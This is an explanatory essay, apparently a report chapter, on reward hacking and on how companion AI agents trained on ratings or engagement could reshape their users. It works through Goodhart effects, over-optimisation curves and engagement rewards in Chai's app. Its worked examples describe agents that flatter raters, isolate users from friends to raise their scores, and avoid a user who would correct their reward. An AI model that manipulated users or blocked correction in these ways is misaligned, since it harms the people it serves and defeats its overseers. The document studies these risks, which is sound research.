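Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if a dishwashing robot could do more good by solving climate change, even though the robot would never discover how to do this while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. For a companion agent, the base policy could be the model before relationship training, and the test would be whether users are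 worse off with the trained agent than with the original model.

### Why the scores rise together first

Training on a proxy often improves the true reward before reducing it, which can make a bad proxy hard to reject early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, because these frequencies cannot be negative and must sum to a fixed total. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's and the true reward's directions is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. This movement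 still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward.

In a hypothetical example, an agent sends 100 replies. Each helpful reply is worth 3 points to the user, each flattering reply 1 and small talk 0. But when rating the replies, the user gives 2 points for help, 3 for flattery and 0 for small talk.

| Stage of training | Helpful replies | Flattering replies | Small talk | Rating (proxy) | Benefit (true reward) |
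|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| No small talk left | 60 | 40 | 0 | 240 | 220 |
| Rating at its maximum | 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 100 |

While the agent has small talk to replace, it can add both help and flattery, so rating and benefit rise together. After that, it can only raise the rating by replacing help with flattery. Each replacement raises the rating by one point and reduces the user's benefit by two. The proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the final policy is not reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the user still ends up better off than at the start. If each flattering reply gave the user only half a point of benefit, the final benefit would be 50, below the starting value of 60, and the policy would count as reward hacking under that definition.

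Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the decline occurs in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses. They varied the environments and the angle between the two rewards, and found a decline in 19.3% of experiments. The decline was less likely when the angle was small, and less severe when the agent gave little weight to later rewards.

They also tested a rule that stops training early, when the proxy gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the largest angle the developer considers possible. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent the decline. Estimating the angle directly requires some way to evaluate the true reward, such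 as expert judgement. For a relationship, that could mean waiting months to find out whether the agent helped.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its scores counted as the true or "gold" scores, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-era policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the following curve fitted well:

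true score = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so it measures how much training has changed the agent. The constant a determines the size of the early gains, and b determines how quickly they disappear. The starting policy's score is set to zero.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true score peaks at about 5.0 when ln d = a/b − 1 = 3, which puts d at about 20. It returns to zero when ln d = a/b = 4, which puts d at about 55. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so the table uses an assumed proxy score that rises by 1.5 points per unit of d.

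| Distance d | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 82.5 |
| True score | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | about 0 |

Between d = 10 and d = 20, the proxy doubles but the true score rises by less than a fifth. After that, the true score falls while the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. A developer who looked only at the proxy could not tell that the true score had peaked.

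Gao and colleagues connect the curve to the four variants. They attribute the early gap between a and the proxy's slope to regressional Goodhart, and b mostly to extremal Goodhart. Simple Gaussian noise could not explain the decline, because the expected true score would then always rise with the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more preference data generally helped. A penalty on KL divergence affected the true score in the same way as stopping early, and did not improve the true score available at a given KL distance. They warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

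Their formula also estimates how much developers gain by collecting new labels during training. If they retrain the reward model so that k successive versions each cover an equal part of the distance, the true score rises by b × d × ln k. With four versions in the example above, the score at d = 20 would be about 12 instead of 5. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. According to the survey, the decline also occurs in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of replies without a separate reward model.

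### Later tests of the curve

The formula is best treated as a fit to GPT-3-era models, from experiments in which another model stood in for people. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for more capable models.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with newer models and a judge with 70 billion parameters. They added the amount of preference data, which the earlier work had not described with a clear formula. In their account, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

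√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer who allows more divergence without collecting more data soon gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. Ignoring constants, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the possible gain by about 40%. This form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores in the main experiment, although a plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain.

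*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes that the best possible gain follows the square root of KL in general. It instead derives the gain as the strength of the KL penalty multiplied by the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The two expressions agree if scores under the starting policy follow a bell curve, as Aouad and colleagues assume in their theory. The paper also finds that optimising a proxy gives results further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and the KL penalty weakens, which supports the general explanation of over-optimisation.

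Neither paper settles what happens with human judges. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used several human ratings per item, for material such as summaries and translations, to predict how much people would gain from gentle optimisation. In the notation used above, their formula is

gain = A × d + B × d²

where A measures how well the proxy matches human ratings on average, and a negative B means that gains start to level off. Gao and colleagues had found the same shape for best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Two proxies with equal correlations can have different values of B, so a good correlation with users' ratings is not enough to predict the result of training. However, Choi and colleagues tested only KL divergences up to 0.10 and make no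 prediction about a later decline.

The later work supports the finding that early gains shrink as optimisation continues. It does not retest Gao and colleagues' exact curve for reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy. Developers should therefore not use that curve's constants to decide when to stop training a companion agent. However, score and quality have also diverged in a counselling experiment with simulated clients.

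### The dispute over what is wrong with proxies

These results concern outcomes, but some philosophers think a proxy can harm people even when the outcomes are good. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. Value capture happens when a person's values are rich or still developing, their surroundings offer a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a 2026 interview about the book *The Score* in which Nguyen still defends the idea.

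Nguyen's concern is that people hand over the work of deciding what they value. They may do this voluntarily, and the step counter may make them walk more. A companion app could have a similar effect by displaying a friendship level that users start to treat as the point of the friendship. Developers can be captured too. Nguyen uses "application capture" for cases where someone still describes their values the same way but applies them through a metric. A team might sincerely say it cares about users' lives and still choose every new version by its average rating.

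In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but does not think distortion is enough to explain it. Proxies always leave something out, but they still help people make decisions when their full values are too complicated to measure. Neth therefore uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to ask when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. In this model, resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the features that matter. Maximising the proxy drives all the other features to their lowest possible level, because any resources spent on them could instead increase a feature the proxy counts.

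Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but better than starting with 2 units of each. To identify the harmful cases, Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and reducing it to the minimum would always make things worse than they are now. Suppose a companion agent's reward ignores honesty, and no amount of warmth could compensate for an agent that is never honest. Full optimisation would then leave the user worse off than no optimisation. The result applies in the long run and does not show how soon the harm would appear.

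Nguyen and Neth could disagree about a metric that improves people's lives but replaces their own judgement. Neth presents the model as support for Nguyen's view that value capture is often bad, and the model's true value can include anything, including self-direction. They could still disagree about whether self-direction is one good among others, which enough warmth or health could outweigh. Neth's approach is easier for reward designers to use because it compares outcomes, but they would miss Nguyen's concern if their account of a good outcome left out the user's role in deciding what a good relationship is.

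### If every objective is a proxy

One might object that complaining about proxies is pointless because every objective a developer can write down is one. On this view, how hard the agent optimises the objective and how well people check the results matter more. Neth and Nguyen both come close to this view. Neth accepts that true value is usually too complicated to use directly and that proxies may be fine if nobody optimises them too hard. Nguyen does not count it as value capture when someone follows a step count for a few months, asks whether they feel better, and changes the goal if they do not.

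The objection is right that the strength of optimisation matters. In the worked example, the same proxy gives a true score of 5 at d = 20 and 0 at d = 55. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove more generally, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective tends to produce catastrophic outcomes, whereas limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable ones. The right amount is hard to find because a developer does not know in advance where the true score will peak.

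Developers therefore need to check the effects of training. Neth suggests "chill optimization", which means optimising a proxy until things get worse, then stopping and trying to build a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but even that is difficult with relationships. The harm may appear long after training, and questionnaires are poor at forecasting how a relationship will change. A user may also become lonelier because of a bereavement rather than the agent. Randomly assigning some users to an older version of the agent would help separate these causes, but the developer would still have to wait for the results.

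Developers also have to keep the check out of the reward. If they train on the loneliness survey they use to detect harm, the survey becomes another proxy. An agent trained on several proxies is less able to neglect any one of them, but it can still sacrifice something none of them measures. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before release. When users do the validating, this works only if the agent has not changed the standards they use to judge it.

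## What changes when the agent can influence the person who gives the score

An agent that talks with someone every evening can affect what they want, what they believe and how they feel, and their ratings depend on all three. The agent can therefore raise its score by better meeting the person's existing standards or by changing those standards.

*REALab* (2020), a platform for studying this problem in simulation, gives the example of an automated assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The ratings go up because the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy. The user might have rejected this plan at the start, but gives good feedback once it has worked. Personalisation does not solve the problem because, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants try to satisfy the preferences they currently infer and fail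 to account for changes in the user.

### A decision process in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead to new situations, and a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

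- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the agent, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the agent's possible actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world state s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action a when it turns s into s′.

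T lets one action change both the world and the person judging it. R_θ lets the same person score the same action differently at different times, and it also covers hypothetical cases, since people can say now how they would want an agent to treat them if they later changed their minds.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. The main example in Carroll and colleagues concerns Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each action as follows:

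| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best by both standards, so the designer has to decide which Bob's preferences the agent should satisfy.

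Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer can't avoid this decision by treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the situation and using a single reward function that takes it into account, because that function still has to use somebody's evaluation. If it uses Bob's evaluation at each moment, the designer has made the choice without noticing.

### Current, initial and final standards

Suppose an interaction lasts H steps. The designer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

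current standards: sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

initial standards: sum of R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

final standards: sum of R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here θt is the person's cognitive state at step t, θ0 is their state at the start and θH is their state at the end. If Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts three steps, the totals are:

| Policy | Current standards | Initial standards | Final standards |
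|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Under *current* standards, the agent loses 100 points once and then gains 100 at every step. This resembles engagement rewards in recommender systems, where each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A chatbot rewarded for a thumbs-up after every reply in a long conversation would have a similar objective.

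A defender of current standards could argue that Bob gains more than he loses if these numbers are right, but only by assuming that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob. Natural Bob could protect himself by reporting a much larger loss, but influenced Bob could then report a larger gain, and so on without limit.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent scored by a person's current standards is rewarded for influence the person never wants. In one cognitive state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them to a more generous state, where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. They prefer inaction in both states, but the agent earns more by influencing them and then collecting the higher scores. If loneliness made a companion app's users rate every reply more generously, the app could gain from making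 them lonelier, even if they always preferred that it didn't.

Initial standards protect natural Bob, but they would work against him if he had started as a conspiracy theorist. The agent would then keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also give an example closer to a social agent, in which Charlie uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy thought patterns at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because a person the agent has kept in one state may ask to stay in it.

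Initial standards can also push a person away from their starting state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is.

*Final* standards have some appeal because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But they leave out every earlier objection, so the agent scores higher by influencing Bob even if the interaction lasts one step. It gets 100 from the Bob it has created, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. A rating at the end of a conversation works in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. By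 the end Alice is truly satisfied, but at the start she might have been horrified by this outcome.

### An invented example of isolation

In this invented example, with numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, a companion agent receives a score from its user every week. Supportive replies score 6 a week. Discouraging the user's outside friendships scores −5 in the first week, because the user dislikes it, and 9 a week after that, because the user has come to rely on the agent.

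Over H weeks, support earns 6H points and isolation earns −5 + 9(H − 1), or 9H − 14. Support is still ahead after four weeks, 24 to 22, but isolation leads 31 to 30 after five, and its lead then grows by three points a week.

Suppose that by their original, week-one standards, the user would score every week of isolation at −5. By their final standards, the now-reliant user would score every week at 9, including the first. Support doesn't change the user's standards, so its total is the same under all three methods.

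| Weeks counted | Support | Isolation, current standards | Isolation, original standards | Isolation, final standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 | −5 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 22 | −20 | 36 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | −25 | 45 |
| 12 | 72 | 94 | −60 | 108 |
| 26 | 156 | 220 | −130 | 234 |

After half a year, isolation scores 64 points higher than support by current standards, but 286 points lower by the original standards. A developer looking only at the weekly scores would see one bad week followed by a lasting improvement.

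Many training methods use a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon. With a weekly discount factor γ, each week's reward counts γ times as much as the previous week's. The total discounted reward is then 6/(1 − γ) for support and −5 + 9γ/(1 − γ) for isolation, so isolation gets more reward when γ exceeds 11/14, or about 0.79. Even a quite short-sighted agent can therefore get more reward from isolation, since at that threshold a reward three months away counts only about 5% as much as an immediate one.

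Making the first week more unpleasant only delays the problem. If the agent lost 500 points for discouraging friendships instead of 5, isolation would still give a higher total reward from week 170, a little over three years in. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the person can be in one of two cognitive states, actions have predictable effects, and the change is permanent. If the best long-run average reward is higher after influencing the person than without influence, then influence is optimal under current standards over a long enough horizon.

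The original standards lead to a sensible result here because the user began with friends and valued them. Suppose the agent instead meets someone who is already reliant, and who scores isolation at 9 and support at 4. Under that person's initial standards, isolation scores higher than support every week, so an agent trained on those standards would help to keep the person reliant.

### Eight notions of alignment

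Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might use when preferences can change. Several of these objectives need a baseline, so the researchers say that an agent influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing.

| Objective | How it scores the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current standards | By the person's standards at each moment | Rewards moving the person to a state that gives higher scores |
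| Final standards | By the person's standards at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial standards | By the person's standards at the start | Lock-in, or pursuit of a goal the person comes to hate |
| Natural change | By the standards the person would have developed without the agent | Gives up on improving that development, and can still reward influence |
| Current standards with a constraint | By current standards, but only for policies that leave the person's development unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
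| Immediate reward | By current standards, ignoring all later rewards | Some influence pays at once, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged standards | By one set of standards that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the standards, and pursuing them can change the person's own |
| Unambiguous improvement | Accepts only policies that every reachable cognitive state rates at least as highly as inaction, then picks one that no other accepted policy improves on for all of them | Often accepts only inaction |

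All eight either permit undesirable influence or are too risk-averse to be practical. The last one is the most careful, but it can still allow useful influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would consider staying undecided the worst outcome now, and also after becoming a cook or a teacher, so the agent may encourage either career. Such agreement is uncommon. In the isolation example, the last one would stop the agent from discouraging friendships, because the user, before being influenced, objects. But it would also stop a therapy chatbot from challenging Charlie's thought patterns if he currently prefers that it do nothing.

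This comparison does not rule out a good objective. Carroll and colleagues use small artificial examples. Each is enough to show that an objective *can* fail, but provides little evidence of how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows how the person would score everything in every cognitive state. Real designers know far less, so their problem is harder. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences should count.

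Inaction is also hard to define for a companion agent. If someone has talked to the agent every night for a year, their natural development could mean how they would have changed if they had never installed it, or how they would change if it went silent tonight. The silence might itself be a shock to a user who relies on the agent.

### What longer and shorter horizons do

Researchers have disagreed about whether developers should prefer long or short horizons. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by showing that the horizon affects influence in several ways at once.

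A longer horizon lets training find strategies that take more steps, and gives the agent more time to make up the reward those strategies lose at first. Both effects appear in the isolation example, where the agent has a strong incentive to discourage friendships if its horizon is six months but none if it is four weeks.

A longer horizon can also account for harms that appear late. A recommender optimised for only the next click may favour misleading headlines, although they eventually make users distrust the site. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. A longer horizon could discourage isolation in the same way. Suppose the isolated user becomes miserable and gives a score of 0 from week ten onwards. Isolation then earns at most 67 points in total. It outscores support over horizons of 5 to 11 weeks but scores lower over horizons of 12 weeks or more. This works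 only if the harm lowers the user's score. If the user remains satisfied as their life narrows, a longer horizon only strengthens the incentive to isolate them.

An agent may be able to influence people in several ways, each of which increases its reward over its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers lengthen its horizon to remove clickbait. The longer horizon lets it learn how to make users addicted. Shortening the horizon again could bring back the clickbait.

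A short horizon also doesn't undo influence that has already happened. An agent that considers only its immediate reward doesn't try to influence natural Bob, but it keeps showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob because he likes them. Similarly, a companion agent with a one-week horizon would support an independent user but keep discouraging friendships for the reliant user who scores isolation at 9 and support at 4. A short horizon would therefore give the least protection to people who are already isolated when they arrive, through bereavement or an earlier app.

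### Hidden incentives to change who the users are

An agent can also raise its average score by changing which people give scores. Suppose 60 users of a companion app rate it 5 and 40 rate it 3, for an average of 4.2. If the app irritates the 40 until they leave, the average rises to 5 even though nobody is better off.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, including changes in who uses a system and what existing users want. The paper calls an existing incentive *hidden* if the training method gives the learner no way to pick up on it, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up on it with enough capacity and experience.

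They tested this with a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating takes away half a point now but adds a full point in the next round. The training algorithm counted only the present reward, so the agent should never have learned to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of better ones and makes small random changes to their training settings. Learners that happened to cooperate had built up an advantage by the time the outer loop compared them, so they were more likely to be copied. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own training still gave no weight to future rewards. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning,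 a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It had wrongly attributed the benefit of its previous move to its current one.

A simulated news recommender showed a similar effect. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of these changes into the simulation, so their result is about how the training method increased them, not how often they happen on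 real platforms.

Companies run similar outer loops. A team might test ten versions of a companion agent, keep the two with the best monthly figures and develop those further. The team is then selecting for effects that take a month to appear, and this may be true even if it trained every version on single replies.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish exploiting a badly designed reward from interfering with the process that produces the reward, which they call reward tampering. When developers train the reward function on human feedback, the agent may be able to influence that training, which is *feedback tampering*. The isolation example can be read as feedback tampering because the agent changes the person whose scores the developer relies on, even though it never touches the developer's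 code.

Their demonstration uses a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. Other squares let the agent change the reward settings itself. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to a positive value, then collects both.

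One proposed solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if the agent takes into account that a correction would change its future behaviour, it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A companion agent could similarly steer its user away from a friend or therapist who might change what the user wants from it. The problem disappears in the grid if the agent plans as though no correction would affect its later actions, but this works only under further assumptions about how the reward function affects the world.

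Everitt and colleagues also use causal diagrams to look for incentives. They point out that a diagram can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists. They thought that the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but they wrote this before current language-model agents, which routinely talk to the person who gives the feedback.

### Are training horizons too short for this to matter?

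This analysis may not apply to chatbots. In the invented example, isolation takes five weeks to benefit the agent, but standard reinforcement learning from human feedback scores one reply at a time. The person giving the score is often a paid annotator who reads a conversation and never meets the agent again. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, this gives the agent an incentive to influence the annotator, not necessarily the person in the conversation.

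The objection gives good reason to doubt that single-reply training would by itself teach an agent to spend weeks making someone dependent. It works less well against influence that raises the score immediately. An annotator judges a reply after reading it, so the reply can affect the standards they use to judge it. Flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out awkward information can all raise the score of a single message.

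Repeated retraining can also lengthen the effective horizon. Suppose a company trains a model to predict whether a user will still be active next month, and the agent always picks the reply with the highest predicted chance of that. The company releases the agent, collects new data, retrains the predictor and repeats. The agent compares only its possible next replies, but each prediction depends on everything the agent and the user will do during the month. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle corresponds to a standard method for solving long-horizon problems, which alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle converges on the policy that is best for the long-term measure.

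They add that accurate predictions are hard to get, users and their circumstances change, and real systems also filter and reorder what they show. It is therefore unknown how strong the effect is in practice. But the setup is ordinary. In 2016, for example, YouTube chose each recommendation by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch during the whole session.

Memory also weakens the objection, because it lets an agent build on the results of earlier influence without having planned it. If the agent remembers that a user responded warmly to criticism of their sister, criticising her again may be the best next reply even if the agent looks no further ahead. The dependence then develops through a series of short-sighted choices.

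Developers can also train on entire conversations, which simulated users make much cheaper. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues described a version in which the same user rates every reply and training maximises the total, but they did not know of it being commonly used. Such training would come close to rewarding each reply by the standards the user holds at the time. With simulated users, what the agent learned about influence would depend on how those users responded. For example, it could not learn to exploit loneliness if they never became lonely.

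Direct evidence for long-horizon influence comes mainly from simulations in which users are programmed to be influenced. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, reports that Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a simple recommender on simulated users who became more polarised when they saw opposing views. The recommender learned to change their preferences. This shows that a basic algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists, but not that real users would respond the same way. Experiments that train language models on approval from gameable users test chatbots more directly.

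### When is it legitimate to change a person?

Changing people is often the purpose of a social agent, as in tutoring or counselling, so designers cannot aim to prevent all influence. Carroll and colleagues show how difficult it is to tell good influence from bad using scores alone. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10; when energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. These are the same scores as in Bob's example. Many people would accept the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but no rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can treat the two cases differently. The designer could add information to the description, such as whether the new beliefs are true, but would have to decide which information matters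 and obtain it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer a way to describe some of what is missing by dividing preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict. Someone who is afraid of crowds may want to stay at home tonight but also want to be at their daughter's wedding in June. Therapy changes the first preference to serve the second. In Bob's case, nothing in the example suggests that he held a deeper commitment that conspiracy theories would help him meet.

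Institutions already shape preferences deliberately. Kanwal and Tran mention moral education, which tries to develop fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns, which treat the wish to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. Medical ethics distinguishes a patient's autonomous choices from those made under coercion or because of illness. For AI systems, Kanwal and Tran propose that changes in a person's values should be coherent, based on good evidence and protected from manipulation. They also propose that the person should endorse the changes on reflection and be better able to act when the future is uncertain as a result of them.

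Endorsement is the hardest of these conditions to use as a test. Asking people afterwards is not enough, because Alice endorses her unhealthy eating only after the assistant has soothed her worries. But if asked beforehand, Charlie might refuse therapy that he would later be glad of. Human therapy partly addresses this problem by agreeing on goals and methods at the start, so that the client consents to a direction of change before knowing exactly where it will lead. The client can also stop, and talks to other people between sessions. An agent that discourages outside friendships removes this last safeguard, because friends are the people most likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

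An agent doesn't have to earn reward for influencing people, even though some influence is unavoidable. Every conversation changes people a little, so one could object that there is no uninfluenced person to protect, and Kanwal and Tran accept much of this objection. Even measuring a preference can affect it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when it is described by the chance of survival instead of the equivalent chance of death. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing the agent's incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. Removing the incentive is often better, because it still allows people to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

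The same advice can be legitimate or not depending on what produced it. Suppose a user has a friend who keeps borrowing money and never repays it. An agent might reasonably suggest some distance, and the user's weekly scores might look like those in the isolation example. If the advice is a response to the friend's behaviour, it should change when the friend starts repaying. If the agent has learned that isolated users give higher scores, it may find fault with a generous friend too. Developers can check this in simulated conversations by changing only the friend's behaviour.

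## Rewards for engagement and retention

A company already records what its users do, so it can reward an agent for engagement or retention (whether people come back) without asking users for ratings. Both also depend on what the agent says when someone is about to stop talking.

### How a chat log becomes a reward

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers used the app's logs in place of paid annotators.

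1. They collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded what the user did next.
2. They labelled a reply 1 if the user went on to send at least two more messages, and 0 otherwise.
3. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict this label from the recent conversation. This was the reward model.
4. During live chats, the main chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score.

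In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0, regardless of content. A goodnight that lets a tired user leave therefore scores lower than a question that draws two more messages.

The fourth step is best-of-n sampling, so the reward affected which replies users saw but was not used to retrain the chatbot. This is gentle optimisation, because choosing the best of four replies shifts the distribution of each reply by a KL divergence of at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. Irvine and colleagues also planned a "data fly-wheel", in which they would use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

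The researchers measured the effect with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. One test followed new users for 30 days and compared versions of a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none. The second reward model used a different label, based on whether the user pressed a button to get another reply.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
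|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% means about 13.

Retention rose least with the label that lengthened conversations the most. The gap in retention between the first two reward models is 12.6 points, about twice its combined margin of error, so the order is likely but not certain. The result suggests that engagement and retention are different goals, even for a company that wants both. The paper's summary links a rise of up to 70% in conversation length to the gain of more than 30% in retention, but the model with that gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

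Other results help explain why companies prefer logs to ratings. When Chai asked users to rate replies, 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. For reward models trained on logs, ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, while a model ten times larger added only about 5, so an app with more users can build a stronger engagement reward. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to the relationship, such as reply speed, and adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

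### Predicting who will come back

Retention is difficult to reward directly because a return visit may come weeks after the reply that encouraged it, so companies look for earlier behaviour that predicts retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Pinterest recommends images and is not a social agent, but a developer could apply the same method to chat logs.

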